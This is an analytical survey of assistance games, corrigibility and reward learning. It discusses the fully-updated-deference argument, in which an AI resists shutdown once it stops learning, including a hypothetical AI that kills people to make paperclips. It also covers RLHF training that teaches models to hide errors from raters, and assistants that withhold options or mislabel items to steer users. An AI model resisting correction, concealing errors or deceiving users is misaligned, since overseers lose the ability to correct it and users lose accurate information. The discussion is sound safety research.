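Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, thinks that this sort of remedy only postpones the problem. The robot eventually has to rent one flat, and must then weight quiet against convenience, choose arbitrarily, or ask the woman. Spizzirri argues that asking about every decision doesn't scale. He objects that assistance games represent uncertainty about which utility function a person has, but not about whether she has one. He relies on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's view that values such as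 liberty and equality have no common measure, and therefore no correct weighting.

This objection is only partly right. The work of Benavoli and colleagues shows that Θ doesn't have to be a set of single utility functions, so a robot could be uncertain about whether her preferences are complete. An assistance game also allows the robot to ask her when the answer is worth the interruption. But designers would still have to decide in advance what forms her preferences might take, and the robot would treat evidence for any other form as noise. Berlin's view is also contested, and someone who thinks there is a right trade-off between quiet and convenience will find the objection much weaker.

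Spizzirri has a separate worry, that an assistant may change people's values. In one of his examples, developers train an assistant to get people's consent before it does anything important. People come to trust it, and then agree to things they would never have approved without that relationship. In the original game, θ stays fixed, so the assistant can learn what the person wants but can't alter it. A designer who lets θ change has to decide whether the assistant should serve the person's original wishes or her current ones. The person's behaviour can't settle this, because the choice requires the kind of normative assumption that Armstrong and Mindermann describe.

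### Learning about biases as well as rewards

One response is to treat the person's biases as another unknown. *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* (De Peuter and Kaski, 2022) describes an assistant that mainly gives advice and leaves the person to act. It maintains a joint probability distribution over her reward function and biases, and updates it whenever she responds.

In their human model, the person first thinks of an action *a* herself and then considers the assistant's suggestion *a′*. Her probability of switching has the same Boltzmann form as in the off-switch game, with Q(*a′*) − Q(*a*) in place of U. The Q-values come from her own picture of the problem, which may be wrong. Suppose the assistant suggests a museum for a day trip. The visit is worth 2 more to her than her own plan, but she overestimates the distance and thinks it is worth 1 less. With β = 1, she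 accepts 27% of the time, compared with 88% if she knew the distance. If she refuses, she may dislike museums or may have the distance wrong. Suggesting a museum next to her hotel would help the assistant find out which. Their planning method accounts for the value of such information when choosing suggestions.

De Peuter and Kaski tested the method in simulations of planning a day trip and managing a shop's stock. The simulated people got more reward with it than with assistants that first learned a reward function and then took over, and the method worked better when it inferred people's biases than when it ignored them. A version that could also act by itself increased the reward further but had weaker safety guarantees, because people can reject bad advice but may not be able to stop a bad action.

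This is consistent with Armstrong and Mindermann, because the designers supply a list of possible biases and a prior over them. Designers could instead try to learn the human model from data before inferring the reward. Skalse and Abate report that an earlier study of this approach found significant practical difficulties.

Considering several models of the human can help even when there are only a few. Suppose the woman at the drinks machine presses the left button, tastes the tea, and presses the right button the next day. A robot that had ruled out confusion treats the two presses as cancelling out and returns to 50% confidence that she prefers coffee. A robot that had allowed a 20% chance that she mixed up the buttons becomes 61% confident, because it can interpret the second press as correcting a mistake. But adding models can also prevent learning. If the robot had thought confusion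 as likely as not, it would have learned nothing from her first press, and a robot that also took seriously the possibility that she always wants the opposite of what she chooses would never learn what she wants.

The woman could also say that she wanted coffee. Speech and action often go wrong for different reasons, so each can correct the other. Ghose and colleagues built a robot system that uses both. Suppose what she says is right 90% of the time, independently of which button she pressed. If she gets tea but says she prefers coffee, the robot should be about 77% confident in coffee. But the 90% is also part of the robot's model of the human. Armstrong and Mindermann note that the order of questions can change what people report as their values, and that people are partly blind to their own biases. Speech therefore helps most with wants that people can easily put into words, such as a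 choice of drink.

### Helping without inferring a reward

An assistant could avoid some of these difficulties by not trying to learn what the person wants. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) proposes that the assistant should increase the person's influence over what happens, whatever she uses it for. The measure of influence is the mutual information between her current action and a future state, which is how much knowing her action helps to predict that state. With $a^H_t$ for her action at time *t* and $s^+$ for the future state, the assistant maximises

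$$\mathcal{E} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, I(a^H_t;\, s^+ \mid s_t)\Big]$$

If both buttons on a drinks machine give tea, a person's choice of button has no effect on what she drinks. If a robot repairs the machine so that one button gives coffee, and she presses each button equally often, her choice carries one bit of information about the drink she gets. The robot can tell that this is an improvement without knowing which drink she likes.

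A theorem supports the method. If a Boltzmann-rational person can eventually reach every state and the assistant looks far enough ahead, then the more influence she has, the higher the guaranteed minimum of her average reward. The average is over a very broad range of equally likely reward functions, so the guarantee may mean little for one person with particular wishes. The algorithm itself doesn't need a model of the human, but it does need to observe her actions.

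In tests on Overcooked, a game in which two players prepare meals together, a program trained to imitate people played the human. The scores on three kitchen layouts were:

| Layout | Increasing influence | Inferring the reward | Random assistant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 69.3 |

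The method did best on every layout. However, the assistant that inferred rewards did no better than a random one on two layouts and barely better on the other, so it was a weak competitor. The experiments also involved no real people. They show that this kind of assistance can work in a fairly complex game, but not that it would beat a good assistant that does infer rewards.

Influence is also an imperfect substitute for what people want. Because the measure uses the person's actual behaviour, someone who always presses the coffee button scores zero, however well the machine works. An assistant that maximises the measure could raise the score by putting her in situations where she is undecided. The paper gives the example of a family that chooses to have a child and then has far fewer options for holidays. An assistant designed only to keep their options open might discourage them from having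 the child. It would need some information about what they want to judge when giving up options is worthwhile.

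## What happens once the assistant has learned all it can

While a robot is unsure whether a woman prefers tea or coffee, her next choice of drink can change what it does. After several hundred mornings, it may be so sure of her preference that her choices no longer affect its behavior. In Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference*, Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI argues that an assistant in this position no longer has a reason to accept correction, and that a clever one will foresee this.

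### The argument in five steps

1. An uncertain assistant defers because the human knows more about θ than it does.
2. It can learn about θ by observing her.
3. Once it has learned all it can, her instructions no longer change its estimate of what is best.
4. From then on, it has no reason to defer to her.
5. An assistant that foresees this has a reason to avoid being shut down now, so that it can act on what it will learn.

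Scott Alexander illustrates the argument with office supplies in Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022). An AI thinks that people want blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples, with equal probability. It starts making blue paperclips, and its programmer lunges for the off switch. It drops the blue theory and is now evenly split between the other two. Suppose the right product is worth 100 and the wrong one nothing, people working without the AI would achieve 60, and finding out what they want would cost 5:

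| Option | They want red paperclips | They want yellow staples | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Make red paperclips | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| Make yellow staples | 0 | 100 | 50 |
| Make half of each | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Shut down and leave it to people | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Stay on, find out, then act | 95 | 95 | 95 |

If the AI could not stay on to find out what people want, it would do best by shutting down, because people at least know what they want. A longer list of theories would strengthen the case for shutting down rather than guessing. With 1,000 equally likely products, a guess is worth 0.1 on average, so people would do better even if they worked very badly. Staying on to find out what people want is still better than shutting down.

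In general, let *u*(θ) be what the assistant could achieve once it knew θ, *v*(θ) what people would achieve after shutting it down, and *c* the cost of staying on and learning. If *b* is its current belief, it prefers to stay on when

$$\sum_\theta b(\theta)\,\big[u(\theta) - v(\theta)\big] > c$$

The left side grows as the assistant becomes more capable, so a stronger assistant has more reason to resist.

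Yudkowsky argues that trying to block step 2 by making the assistant believe it can't learn θ undermines step 1. The assistant defers only if it expects people to do different things depending on what they want, and in that case it can learn about θ by watching them. If people would do much the same thing under every θ, and that worked fairly well under all of them, the assistant could probably find something that worked even better.

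Some uncertainty might have nothing to do with human behaviour, but then the assistant has no reason to consult people about it. It averages over the possibilities that remain:

$$\bar r(s, a) = \sum_\theta b_{\text{final}}(\theta)\, r(s, a; \theta)$$

From then on, the assistant behaves like an agent with the fixed reward function *r̄*. The argument therefore requires only that the assistant run out of evidence worth collecting, not that it become certain. The assistant also has the same reason to stop people from editing its prior as an ordinary agent has to stop them from editing its reward function.

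Yudkowsky looks for a solution in a puzzle called Death in Damascus. Death, an excellent predictor, tells you that you will die in whichever city you choose, Damascus or Aleppo. Similarly, Yudkowsky wants an AI to believe that whatever it concludes about its goals will be wrong, even after it has allowed for this, and that only shutting down avoids the error. Ordinary Bayesian agents instead take each new piece of evidence into account and then trust the result. Some non-standard decision theories can represent the puzzle, but he doesn't know whether any of them would yield the AI he wants.

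### What the AI should infer from the switch

Stuart Russell, whose research centre at Berkeley works on assistance games, objected to step 5 in an exchange published by Astral Codex Ten. He treats "keep observing" as another plan that the AI can announce and then wait for people to permit or veto. As in the off-switch game, the AI will wait unless it is already certain what they will decide. If observing is guaranteed to be harmless, he doesn't see the problem with the AI continuing to do it.

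The table supports him if the programmer is rational and knows what the AI would do next. She would get 95 by leaving the AI on and 60 by shutting it down, so she wouldn't touch the switch. If she reaches for the switch anyway, either she has made a mistake or the table is wrong. An AI that trusts her judgement should conclude that the table is wrong, and that staying on is probably bad in some way it hasn't understood. But the AI in the example learns only that she doesn't want blue paperclips.

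It can ignore the larger lesson for two reasons. It may think she is likely to err, and so disobey much as the robot does in the 100-round game. Or its reward space may contain nothing that would explain her decision, as in Alexander's other version of the story. There, an AI wants to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour and is uncertain only about the colour. When people try to shut it down, it asks them for the colour. They say red, so it kills them all and makes red paperclips. Carey's sign error worked in the same way, since the assistant was uncertain about everything except the thing it had got wrong.

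Russell complained that an AI could be this certain only if someone gave it a prior that ruled out everything except coloured paperclips. He added that if the prior excluded the true reward function but included one 0.1% different, people would still get at least 99.9% of the possible value, probably far more than they could achieve alone. Alexander had used the same 0.1% to argue that an AI with a slightly wrong goal will still refuse to be switched off. Both can be right, but Russell's figure assumes that a small error in the goal causes a small loss. In the kitchen game, a robot that gets three of soup's four units right and replaces the fourth with bread earns nothing.

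Yudkowsky answered that any rule people currently know how to state would leave the AI, after all its learning, with an average reward function that would destroy everything people value if the AI maximized it. He said he isn't worried about a prior chosen to be absurd. Alexander declined to take a side, but thought the crux was whether the AI could end up with a model of human wishes that was wrong and couldn't be corrected.

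### Becoming certain of something false

A small example shows how this can happen without an absurd prior. Suppose a person approves 60% of an assistant's proposals. The assistant considers two hypotheses about her equally likely, one that she approves 50% and the other that she approves 80%. In 100 typical observations, she approves 60 proposals and refuses 40. The odds in favour of the 50% hypothesis are then

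$$\frac{0.5^{60} \times 0.5^{40}}{0.8^{60} \times 0.2^{40}} = 0.625^{60} \times 2.5^{40} \approx 4{,}700$$

to 1. The assistant is 99.98% sure of something false. After 200 typical observations, the odds are about 22 million to 1. Bayes' rule only compares the hypotheses with each other, so more evidence keeps increasing the assistant's confidence in whichever predicts her behaviour less badly.

This can remove the assistant's reason to defer. Suppose the 50% hypothesis is that she answers at random, while the 80% hypothesis is that she judges well and most proposals are good. Suppose also that she actually judges well, but 40% of the proposals are bad. The assistant becomes almost certain that her answers carry no information. It then gains nothing by waiting for them, as in the off-switch calculation. If it thinks its proposals are good on average, it will carry them all out.

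She can't easily correct it. Eighteen approvals in a row after the first 100 observations would bring the odds back to about even, but the assistant would then be split between two false hypotheses. If it had also considered the true one, even with a prior of one in a million, more evidence would have led the assistant to it, because a thousand typical observations favour a 60% approval rate over 50% by more than 500 million to 1.

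A designer looking at the same record could notice the problem. Someone who approves half of all proposals on average will approve at least 60 out of 100 only about 3% of the time, and at least 600 out of 1,000 almost never. But an assistant that gives every other explanation a probability of zero can't detect the problem from its own beliefs, because it will treat even a very strange record as a coincidence.

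### Vendrov and Christiano

Ivan Vendrov, defending the use of uncertainty in assistants, argues that the example on Arbital fails because the human's true goal isn't among the three goals that the AI considers. Anyone who favours this approach, he says, would insist on giving the true goal some probability. In that case, an AI that refuses to shut down expects to serve people's true goals better by staying on. The refusal is good for people if the AI is right. Otherwise the AI has a mistaken belief, and more capable AIs should have fewer of those. A bug could still cause the mistake, but bugs are a risk for nearly every approach to safety.

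He concludes that full updating isn't a separate problem. The remaining dangers are that the prior is wrong and that developers will select AIs for their ability to get things done at the expense of accurate beliefs. He leaves open whether these problems can be solved.

Vendrov is right that the outcome in Yudkowsky's example depends mostly on the prior. His claim about capability is weaker, because what the AI counts as a mistake depends partly on its prior and its human model. In the approval example, a faster computer would only reach the false conclusion sooner. He also suggests that a suitable prior is easy to describe in the abstract, since one could spread probability over all computer programs. That prior would include the true reward function, but the AI would still need a human model. The prior would also include the reversed version of the human's wishes that Armstrong and Mindermann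 describe, which would fit everything the human did.

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, answered that uncertainty doesn't make an AI corrigible after it has updated on all the evidence, so someone still has to write down a method of learning values that gives the right answer in the limit of infinite data. Many researchers think this is very hard and are interested in corrigibility because it might let them avoid it. For them, the point of Yudkowsky's argument is that uncertainty can't let them avoid it.

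Christiano still saw reasons for optimism, since the limit may be far away and a system that is good enough for now could be useful. After talking to Russell, he understood Russell to believe that cognitive science might keep up with AI, so that the best available prior is always good enough for the AIs of the day. Christiano found this mostly plausible for a short period, or if AIs do much of the cognitive science. But he was less excited about uncertainty as protection against the worst failures, because if an AI kills everyone, the reason probably won't be that it was unsure whether people wanted to die.

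Vendrov replied that their remaining disagreement was perhaps only about teaching. He would rather show people how hard it is to infer goals from imperfect behaviour than tell them that the approach violates corrigibility, an argument that had confused him. Neither thought that uncertainty could make up for a badly wrong prior or human model, and both thought that imperfect value learning could give people more time.

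### The toddler and the thousand years

Rohin Shah, who has also written about assistance games, sees nothing wrong with an assistant that sometimes refuses to be switched off. His example is a toddler who, in a fit of anger, wishes its parents were dead. Parents who cared only about the toddler's wellbeing wouldn't grant the wish. The same reasoning applies to the toddler in the self-driving car.

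The example works because everyone knows the parents are right about what the toddler needs, whereas people facing an AI that refuses to shut down don't know whether it is right. A well-informed assistant and one that has become certain of something false would both refuse and say that people will thank them later. Shah accepts that this narrows the safety margins.

He also thinks a correctly specified assistant would learn a great deal before it acted on a fixed reward. Suppose it has a billion years in which to improve the universe. Shah says it should spend a thousand of them learning a single bit about the reward function if that has more than a one in a million chance of doubling the value it produces. His arithmetic is correct if value accrues evenly over time. A thousand years is a millionth of the total, so waiting costs a millionth of the value. If *p* is the chance of doubling the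 value, learning is worthwhile when

$$(1 + p)(1 - 10^{-6}) > 1, \quad \text{or} \quad p > \frac{10^{-6}}{1 - 10^{-6}} \approx 10^{-6}$$

The conclusion depends heavily on the assistant valuing the distant future as much as the present, but the original game has a discount factor. If value falls by 0.1% per year, a thousand-year delay loses about 63% of it, and the assistant shouldn't wait even if waiting were certain to double what was left.

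The chance *p* also comes from the assistant's own beliefs. In the approval example, the odds against the 80% hypothesis pass a million to one after about 165 typical observations. An assistant that compared only those two hypotheses would then put its chance of being wrong below one in a million, and wouldn't spend the thousand years. If it did, it would become even more certain of the false hypothesis. This doesn't refute Shah, who explicitly makes an exception for misspecification, but it does mean that an assistant's willingness to keep learning offers little protection against the errors that worry Yudkowsky.

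Shah doubts such errors would easily be fatal, because people leave so much evidence that they don't want to be murdered. One critic replied that an assistant which learns only from people's actions has to infer how they value a possible future from what they do to bring it about. Almost nobody spends their time writing a program that would create a utopia, and a Boltzmann model could badly misread this as evidence that people don't want one. Shah answered that a realistic assistant would also learn from what people say, and that they can tell it which futures would be terrible. This seems plausible for the worst outcomes, since even a crude model of speech should get those right, but it's less reassuring about outcomes nobody has thought to describe.

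### Whether deference from ignorance is corrigibility

*Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures* (2022) records an argument about these questions. Yudkowsky expects that when an AI becomes much more capable, its skill at pursuing goals will carry over to new situations but its corrigibility won't, because corrigibility conflicts with pursuing goals effectively. Thornley gives some support to the claim of a conflict in *The shutdown problem* (2024). He proves that agents satisfying innocuous-looking conditions will often try to cause or prevent the pressing of a shutdown button, even when they must give something up to do so.

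Shah offered CIRL as a counterexample. A CIRL agent maximises expected reward, yet early on it asks about people's preferences, chooses its questions well and is careful about anything irreversible. He agreed that it would eventually stop accepting corrections, but thought that by then it should have learned what people want. Yudkowsky replied that he would do the same if he woke up in an alien world, and he isn't corrigible. An agent that asks questions to find out what is best will stop when it thinks it knows. If designers had a prior and a human model that led it to the right answer, they wouldn't need it to be corrigible. If they didn't, it would cooperate, for example by grabbing the hand of someone about to fall off a cliff, only while its goals happened to agree with theirs.

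Nate Soares, who also took part, wrote that corrigibility is for "surviving your civilization's inability to do the job right on the first ...". He pointed out that a young, weak AI could behave the same way under correction whether it was corrigible, was pursuing good ends and found the correction informative, or had bad goals and feared being shut down. For Soares, one sign that CIRL isn't corrigible is that a CIRL agent no longer accepts correction when it is old and strong.

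Shah then distinguished two purposes. One is to survive design mistakes, which he conceded CIRL doesn't help with. The other, which he called "dialing in on goodness", is to have the AI work out what people want instead of having designers specify it. Richard Ngo, another participant, objected that a program playing the strategy game StarCraft also sends scouts to find out how to win, so careful learning is no evidence of whether the thing being learned is good. Shah agreed, and said he was claiming only that an agent can maximise expected reward and still behave this way while it learns, which nobody in the discussion disputed.

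Much of the argument was therefore about the meaning of "corrigibility". Yudkowsky, who had chosen the word, wanted to reserve it for whatever stops an AI from turning against people who have built it slightly wrong. Deference from ignorance doesn't meet that definition, because it fails when the prior or the human model is wrong, and those are the cases the property is meant to cover. The behaviour Shah described is still useful, whatever it is called. Shah later observed that parents who are accidentally hurting a child stop when it cries, although they know far more than the child does, because the child has one piece of information they lack. An assistant could likewise remain open to some corrections long after it had surpassed people in most respects, though it would treat each one as evidence, not as an order.

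Yudkowsky and Shah also disagree about facts. Yudkowsky thinks that every prior and human model anyone knows how to write would lead a powerful AI to disaster, while Shah thinks a good enough one may be within reach. The approval example shows that the kind of failure Yudkowsky expects is possible, but one small model can't show how likely it is. They also disagree about how much people can learn from mistakes with AIs that are still weak enough to control. Shah mostly rejects the idea that such AIs reveal almost nothing about stronger ones. Yudkowsky compared learning from them to what early AI researchers learned in the 1950s, when they planned to make rapid progress over one summer. They learned from the plan's failure that the problem was harder than they had hoped, but not how to solve it.

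## Using the game to analyse reward learning

Shah and Yudkowsky were arguing about an assistant built to solve the game, but the game can also describe systems that nobody designed with it in mind. Most methods of reward learning, which infer a reward function from what people do or say and then optimise it, are special cases of an assistance game. Each method fixes the human's policy, the actions she can use to communicate, and when she can take them.

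In inverse reinforcement learning, for example, the human acts as an expert would, communicates only by doing the task, and finishes before the robot starts. Chan and colleagues replaced the expert with someone who is still learning what she likes.

### One formula for many kinds of evidence

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, give these methods a common form. Whatever the person does, the robot treats it as a roughly rational choice given her reward function, even if she isn't trying to tell it anything. Let C be the set of things she could have done, and V_θ(c) the reward she can expect from choosing *c*. With the Boltzmann model,

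$$P(c \mid \theta) = \frac{\exp(\beta V_\theta(c))}{\sum_{c' \in C} \exp(\beta V_\theta(c'))}$$

Suppose a robot delivers parcels on a campus and doesn't know whether its owner minds it crossing the grass. Going round is worth 1 to her either way. Crossing is worth −1 if she minds and 3 if she doesn't. The robot starts with even odds and assumes β = 1. If she steers it round the grass herself, it becomes 88% confident that she minds. It becomes equally confident if she watches recordings of both routes and prefers the longer one, or if it sets off across the grass and she pushes it back towards the path. In each case she chose the long route over the short one.

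If the person switches the robot off as it reaches the grass, the alternative to crossing is no delivery, worth 0. Someone who minds would press the switch 73% of the time and someone who doesn't would press it 5% of the time, so the robot's confidence that the person minds rises to 94%. The switch is stronger evidence than the push because someone who doesn't mind would give up 3 by pressing it, but only 2 by sending the robot round.

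A shared form also makes evidence easy to combine. If she prefers the longer route on video and later presses the switch, the robot multiplies the two likelihood ratios and becomes 99% confident. This assumes that her mistakes are independent. If she chose the longer route both times because she thought the grass was a flower bed, the robot has counted one mistake twice.

### A written reward function as evidence

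Writing a reward function is also something a person does, so a robot can treat it as evidence too. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, argue that a designer usually has particular training scenarios in mind, and that the robot should interpret her reward function in the light of those scenarios. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) sets out the assumption compactly. The designer knows the true reward *r*\* only implicitly, and picks a proxy *r̃* that makes the robot behave well by *r*\* in the training environment. In Boltzmann form,

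$$P(\tilde r \mid r^*) \propto \exp\big(\beta\, \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim \pi(\cdot \mid \tilde r)}[r^*(\xi)]\big)$$

where ξ is the path the robot takes in training when it optimises *r̃*. The robot knows *r̃*, the other proxies she could have written, and the training environment, and it infers *r*\*.

Suppose the owner writes a reward function with a penalty for grass, and the training campus has grass but no flower beds. The penalty is informative, because without it the robot would have crossed the grass in training. Her reward function also gives flower beds a weight of zero, but any other weight would have led to the same behaviour in training. The zero is therefore no evidence about what she wants, and the robot should not change its probabilities about flower beds because of it. A robot that reads the reward function literally will drive through them.

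Now the robot moves to a campus where a shortcut through a flower bed would increase the reward by 2. If it thinks there is a 5% chance that crossing the bed would reduce her reward by 50, the expected loss is 2.5 and it goes round. If it thinks the chance is 1%, the expected loss is 0.5 and a robot that maximises expected reward drives through. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues have the robot plan in a risk-averse way, so it would avoid the flower bed in both cases. Their experiments suggest that this can reduce side effects and reward hacking. Risk aversion is an addition to the assistance game, in which the players maximise expected reward.

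The robot could also look at the flowers. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) point out in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* that people have usually arranged their surroundings to suit themselves before a robot arrives, so the state of those surroundings is evidence of what they want. Suppose the flower bed lies on the shortest route between two busy buildings. The flowers would have had a 90% chance of surviving the term if people cared about them, and a 5% chance if nobody did. Seeing them intact raises the robot's probability that people care from 1% to about 15%. The expected loss from crossing is then 7.7, so the robot goes round even without risk aversion.

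Neither method helps with a property that the robot can't represent, such as the sore throats that the drinks robot had no feature for. If the training campus has no flower beds, inverse reward design also can't distinguish a designer who deliberately gives them a weight of zero from one who forgot them. Both designers write the same reward function, so the robot will behave the same way in either case.

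### Learning and acting together

A robot could collect evidence, settle on a reward function, and then act without learning any more. This is an assistance game in two phases, much like the paperclip game, except that actions in the learning phase earn no reward.

*Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (Shah, Freire and colleagues, 2020) compares assistance with reward learning. Emmons and colleagues credit it with a definition of the game that allows partial observation. They also mention its construction for treating the human as part of the environment, as in the hidden-goal model, which reduces the game to a POMDP with the assistant as the only agent.

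This construction makes the two approaches easy to compare. Once the human's policy is fixed, an assistant can do anything that the two-phase robot can, because it is free to do all its asking first and never learn again. So

$$\max_{\pi \in \Pi_{\text{two-phase}}} V(\pi) \;\leq\; \max_{\pi \in \Pi_{\text{all}}} V(\pi)$$

The gap depends on what the separation rules out. Suppose the delivery robot works from 9 a.m. to 2 p.m. and has ten parcels, each taking half an hour. Nine go by path and are worth 1 each. The tenth is the one that might cross the grass. The robot's owner can't answer questions until noon.

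| What the robot does | Parcels delivered | Average reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Waits until noon, asks, then delivers | 4 | 5 |
| Starts at 9 and guesses about the grass | 10 | 10 |
| Starts at 9 with the path deliveries, asks at noon | 10 | 11 |

Only an assistant that mixes learning with acting can follow the best of these plans. It identifies the jobs that don't depend on the answer to its question and does them while it waits for the answer.

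The robot also has a reason to choose questions by how much their answers would raise the average reward. It may not know which of eight colours its owner would like it to be, and the answer would give it three bits of information about her preferences. The answer about the grass would give it one bit. If the robot chose questions by how much they reveal about θ, it would ask about the colour, although no delivery depends on it. The answer about the grass raises the average reward by 1. On a day when every address is on a path, that answer wouldn't raise the reward either, so the robot doesn't ask about the grass.

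The owner may also give evidence of her preferences without being asked. At lunchtime she walks round the grass, although she is late. Suppose people who mind others crossing it do this 90% of the time, and people who don't mind do it 30%. The robot's confidence that she minds rises from 50% to 75%, and the value of asking her falls from 1 to 0.5. If a question lowers her payoff by 0.7, the robot now does better to go round without asking. A robot that had finished learning at 9 would ignore her walk.

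The inequality depends on the robot having a correct model of the human. If she walked round the grass because it was muddy, the robot that learned from her was misled, while the one that ignored her was not.

Engineers can also get some of these benefits while keeping the phases separate, by alternating between them or by choosing questions according to their effect on later decisions. Both changes make the system more like an assistance game. *Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist*, by Woodward, Finn and Hausman (2020), gives another reason to alternate, which is that people often supply rewards and demonstrations before training starts, when they know least about what would help the machine. Emmons and colleagues report that neural networks Woodward and colleagues trained on an assistance game learned to share information, seek it and answer questions.

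### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

In RLHF, developers fit a reward model to raters' choices between pairs of answers, then train a language model to score highly on it. Emmons and colleagues describe this as an assistance game in which only the raters know θ. The raters' only action is to choose between two options, and the assistant's final policy maximises the reward estimated from those choices.

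In the usual version, the reward model gives each answer a single score. The language model is trained as if that score were right, even if the raters' choices left a lot of uncertainty about θ. A policy that maximised the score would resemble the robot in the off-switch game that is certain of its objective, so it would have no reason to defer out of uncertainty. If a language model trained this way stops when a user tells it to, the reason is more likely that raters preferred answers that complied than that the model is uncertain about θ.

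Separating learning from acting removes one bad incentive. After training ends, the model can't change the reward estimate, so it can't gain by influencing the people who supply the evidence. The incentive returns if developers keep training the model on its users' reactions. Williams, Carroll and colleagues studied this case in *Targeted Manipulation and Deception Emerge when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024).

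During training, a model can benefit from looking better than it is, and Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) showed that RLHF can give it a reason to hide error messages from raters. Emmons and colleagues use a similar case to show that an optimal assistant would reveal errors instead. An assistant is installing CUDA, software for running programs on graphics processors, on a remote machine where logging is off. The installation works half the time. The assistant can switch logging on first, so that the user sees whether the installation worked. She then decides whether to run an experiment, which is worth +1 if CUDA is installed and −2 if it isn't.

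With logging off, running the experiment is worth −0.5 on average, so she doesn't run it and gets 0. With logging on, she runs it only when the installation has worked, and gets 0.5 on average. Now suppose a rater simply marks down any transcript that contains an error:

| | Logging off | Logging on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average value to the user | 0 | 0.5 |
| Transcripts with no visible error | 100% | 50% |

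Training on these ratings teaches the model to leave logging off.

The problem is in the human model. The training method treats the rater's choice as a judgement of what happened, but she was judging only what she could see. If she knew that logging was off, she would give the silent installation an even chance of having failed, and hiding the error would no longer bring an advantage. More uncertainty about θ would not help, because everyone involved already agrees that a working installation is better than a failed one.

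Laidlaw and colleagues note that RLHF, unlike an assistance game, doesn't require a model that predicts people's responses. This makes RLHF much easier to use. But RLHF still relies on an assumption about how ratings depend on θ, and the CUDA case shows what can happen when that assumption is wrong.

### Why a perfect assistant might hide things

The assistant in the CUDA example knows nothing that the user couldn't also see. Emmons and colleagues prove that every game with this property has an optimal pair of policies in which the assistant never interferes with the human's observations. They count an action as interference if another action would have the same effect on the world and the immediate reward but would give the human more information.

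The result changes when the assistant has private information. Suppose the user asks for a list of available CUDA versions. There are six, but only two work with her other software, and only the assistant knows which two. It can't send her a message, but it can remove items from the list. With the full list, she has a one in three chance of picking a version that works. If the assistant removes the four incompatible versions, she is sure to succeed, and every optimal pair of policies in this game involves hiding versions from her.

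Someone who knows that the assistant removes exactly the incompatible versions learns more from the short list than from the full one. Emmons and colleagues therefore also define interference for whole policies, which accounts for what the human can infer from knowing the policy. They prove that there is always an optimal pair of policies that avoids this kind of interference. But users of a commercial assistant rarely know its policy, so the definition based on single actions probably fits their situation better.

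In an experiment, Emmons and colleagues measured the trade-off between guiding a person and depriving her of information. She chooses among five products, each worth the sum of two numbers drawn at random between 0 and 1. She sees one number for each product, and the assistant may know the other. The assistant can't tell her what it knows, but it can hide products. If she always picks the best product by the numbers she sees, the average payoff works out as follows:

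| Products the assistant hides | It knows none of the other numbers | It knows all five |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| 1 | 1.30 | 1.38 |
| 2 | 1.25 | 1.42 |
| 3 | 1.17 | 1.42 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 1.33 |

A well-informed assistant does best by hiding two or three products, while an ignorant one can only do harm by hiding any. Hiding four amounts to choosing for her, which makes no use of what she knows. If the assistant could simply tell her its five numbers, the average would be 1.48, so hiding products is a poor substitute for telling her what it knows. Emmons and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations with noisier people, where an assistant that knew more had more reason to hide products.

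They also varied how rational the person was, with an assistant that knew two of the numbers. When she chose almost at random, the best policy was to hide four products, which raised her average from about 1.00 to 1.21. If the assistant has misjudged her and she chooses well, the same policy lowers her average from 1.33 to 1.21. An assistant that underestimates people therefore takes decisions away from them, and they may not notice because they never see the options it removed.

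### False choices and short summaries

An assistant may also interfere with what a person sees so that it can learn about her. In another example from Emmons and colleagues, a user picks one of two computers for a job. She cares a lot about whether a computer is built for graphics processors or ordinary ones, and slightly about who made the ordinary processor. Both computers available today are built for ordinary processors, so her choice will reveal only the slight preference. Later, the assistant will have to choose between the two kinds for her.

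Suppose the strong preference is worth 10 and the slight one is worth 1. If the assistant describes the computers accurately, she gets 1 today and 5 on average from its guess later, a total of 6. If it falsely labels one of them as a graphics machine, she gets the processor she slightly prefers only half the time, which is worth 0.5 on average. But her choice reveals the strong preference, so she gets 10 later, for a total of 10.5.

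The assistant has served her interests by lying to her about a computer. If the user is one of the assistant's programmers, this violates Soares and colleagues' condition against deception. Emmons and colleagues use the term "interference" rather than "deception" because a person who knows the assistant's policy can still form accurate probabilities. But the lie works only because she believes the label.

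They prove that this motive isn't needed if the two can send each other messages freely. They also argue that asking before every decision would be cumbersome. That argument is weak in this example, since her preference doesn't change and one answer would settle every later choice. It is stronger for an assistant that would need answers to hundreds of questions.

A person's mistakes can be another reason to hide information, even when neither side has any secrets. Suppose a user has to pick one of two settings for a command. One is worth 0, and the other is worth 1 or 7 with equal probability. The assistant can show her the manual, which gives the exact values, or a summary that only identifies the better setting. A Boltzmann-rational user with β = 1 gets 3.93 on average with the summary and 3.86 with the manual.

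This happens in the mathematics because the Boltzmann model assumes that people make more mistakes when the options differ less in value. With the manual, she picks the worse setting 27% of the time when the difference is only 1. With the summary, she thinks the difference is 4 on average, so she errs only 2% of the time. Emmons and colleagues give a slightly different explanation, which is that people are more likely to misread the longer document.

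The benefit also depends on how careless she is. With β = 0.5, she gets 3.52 from the summary and 3.71 from the manual, so the assistant should show her everything. Emmons and colleagues prove that for every β there is some game in which hiding information helps, but an assistant would need a good estimate of β to know whether it is in such a game.

### Language-model assistants

Emmons and colleagues have commercial chatbots in mind. Some of these search the web and show the user only a summary, so they select what she sees every time she uses them. Emmons and colleagues suggest that designers could have assistants disclose omissions and let users override them. Their theorems support this advice, because an assistant that can explain itself without any drawback has no need to interfere. In practice, explanations take time to read and people misunderstand them, so some omissions will remain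 useful.

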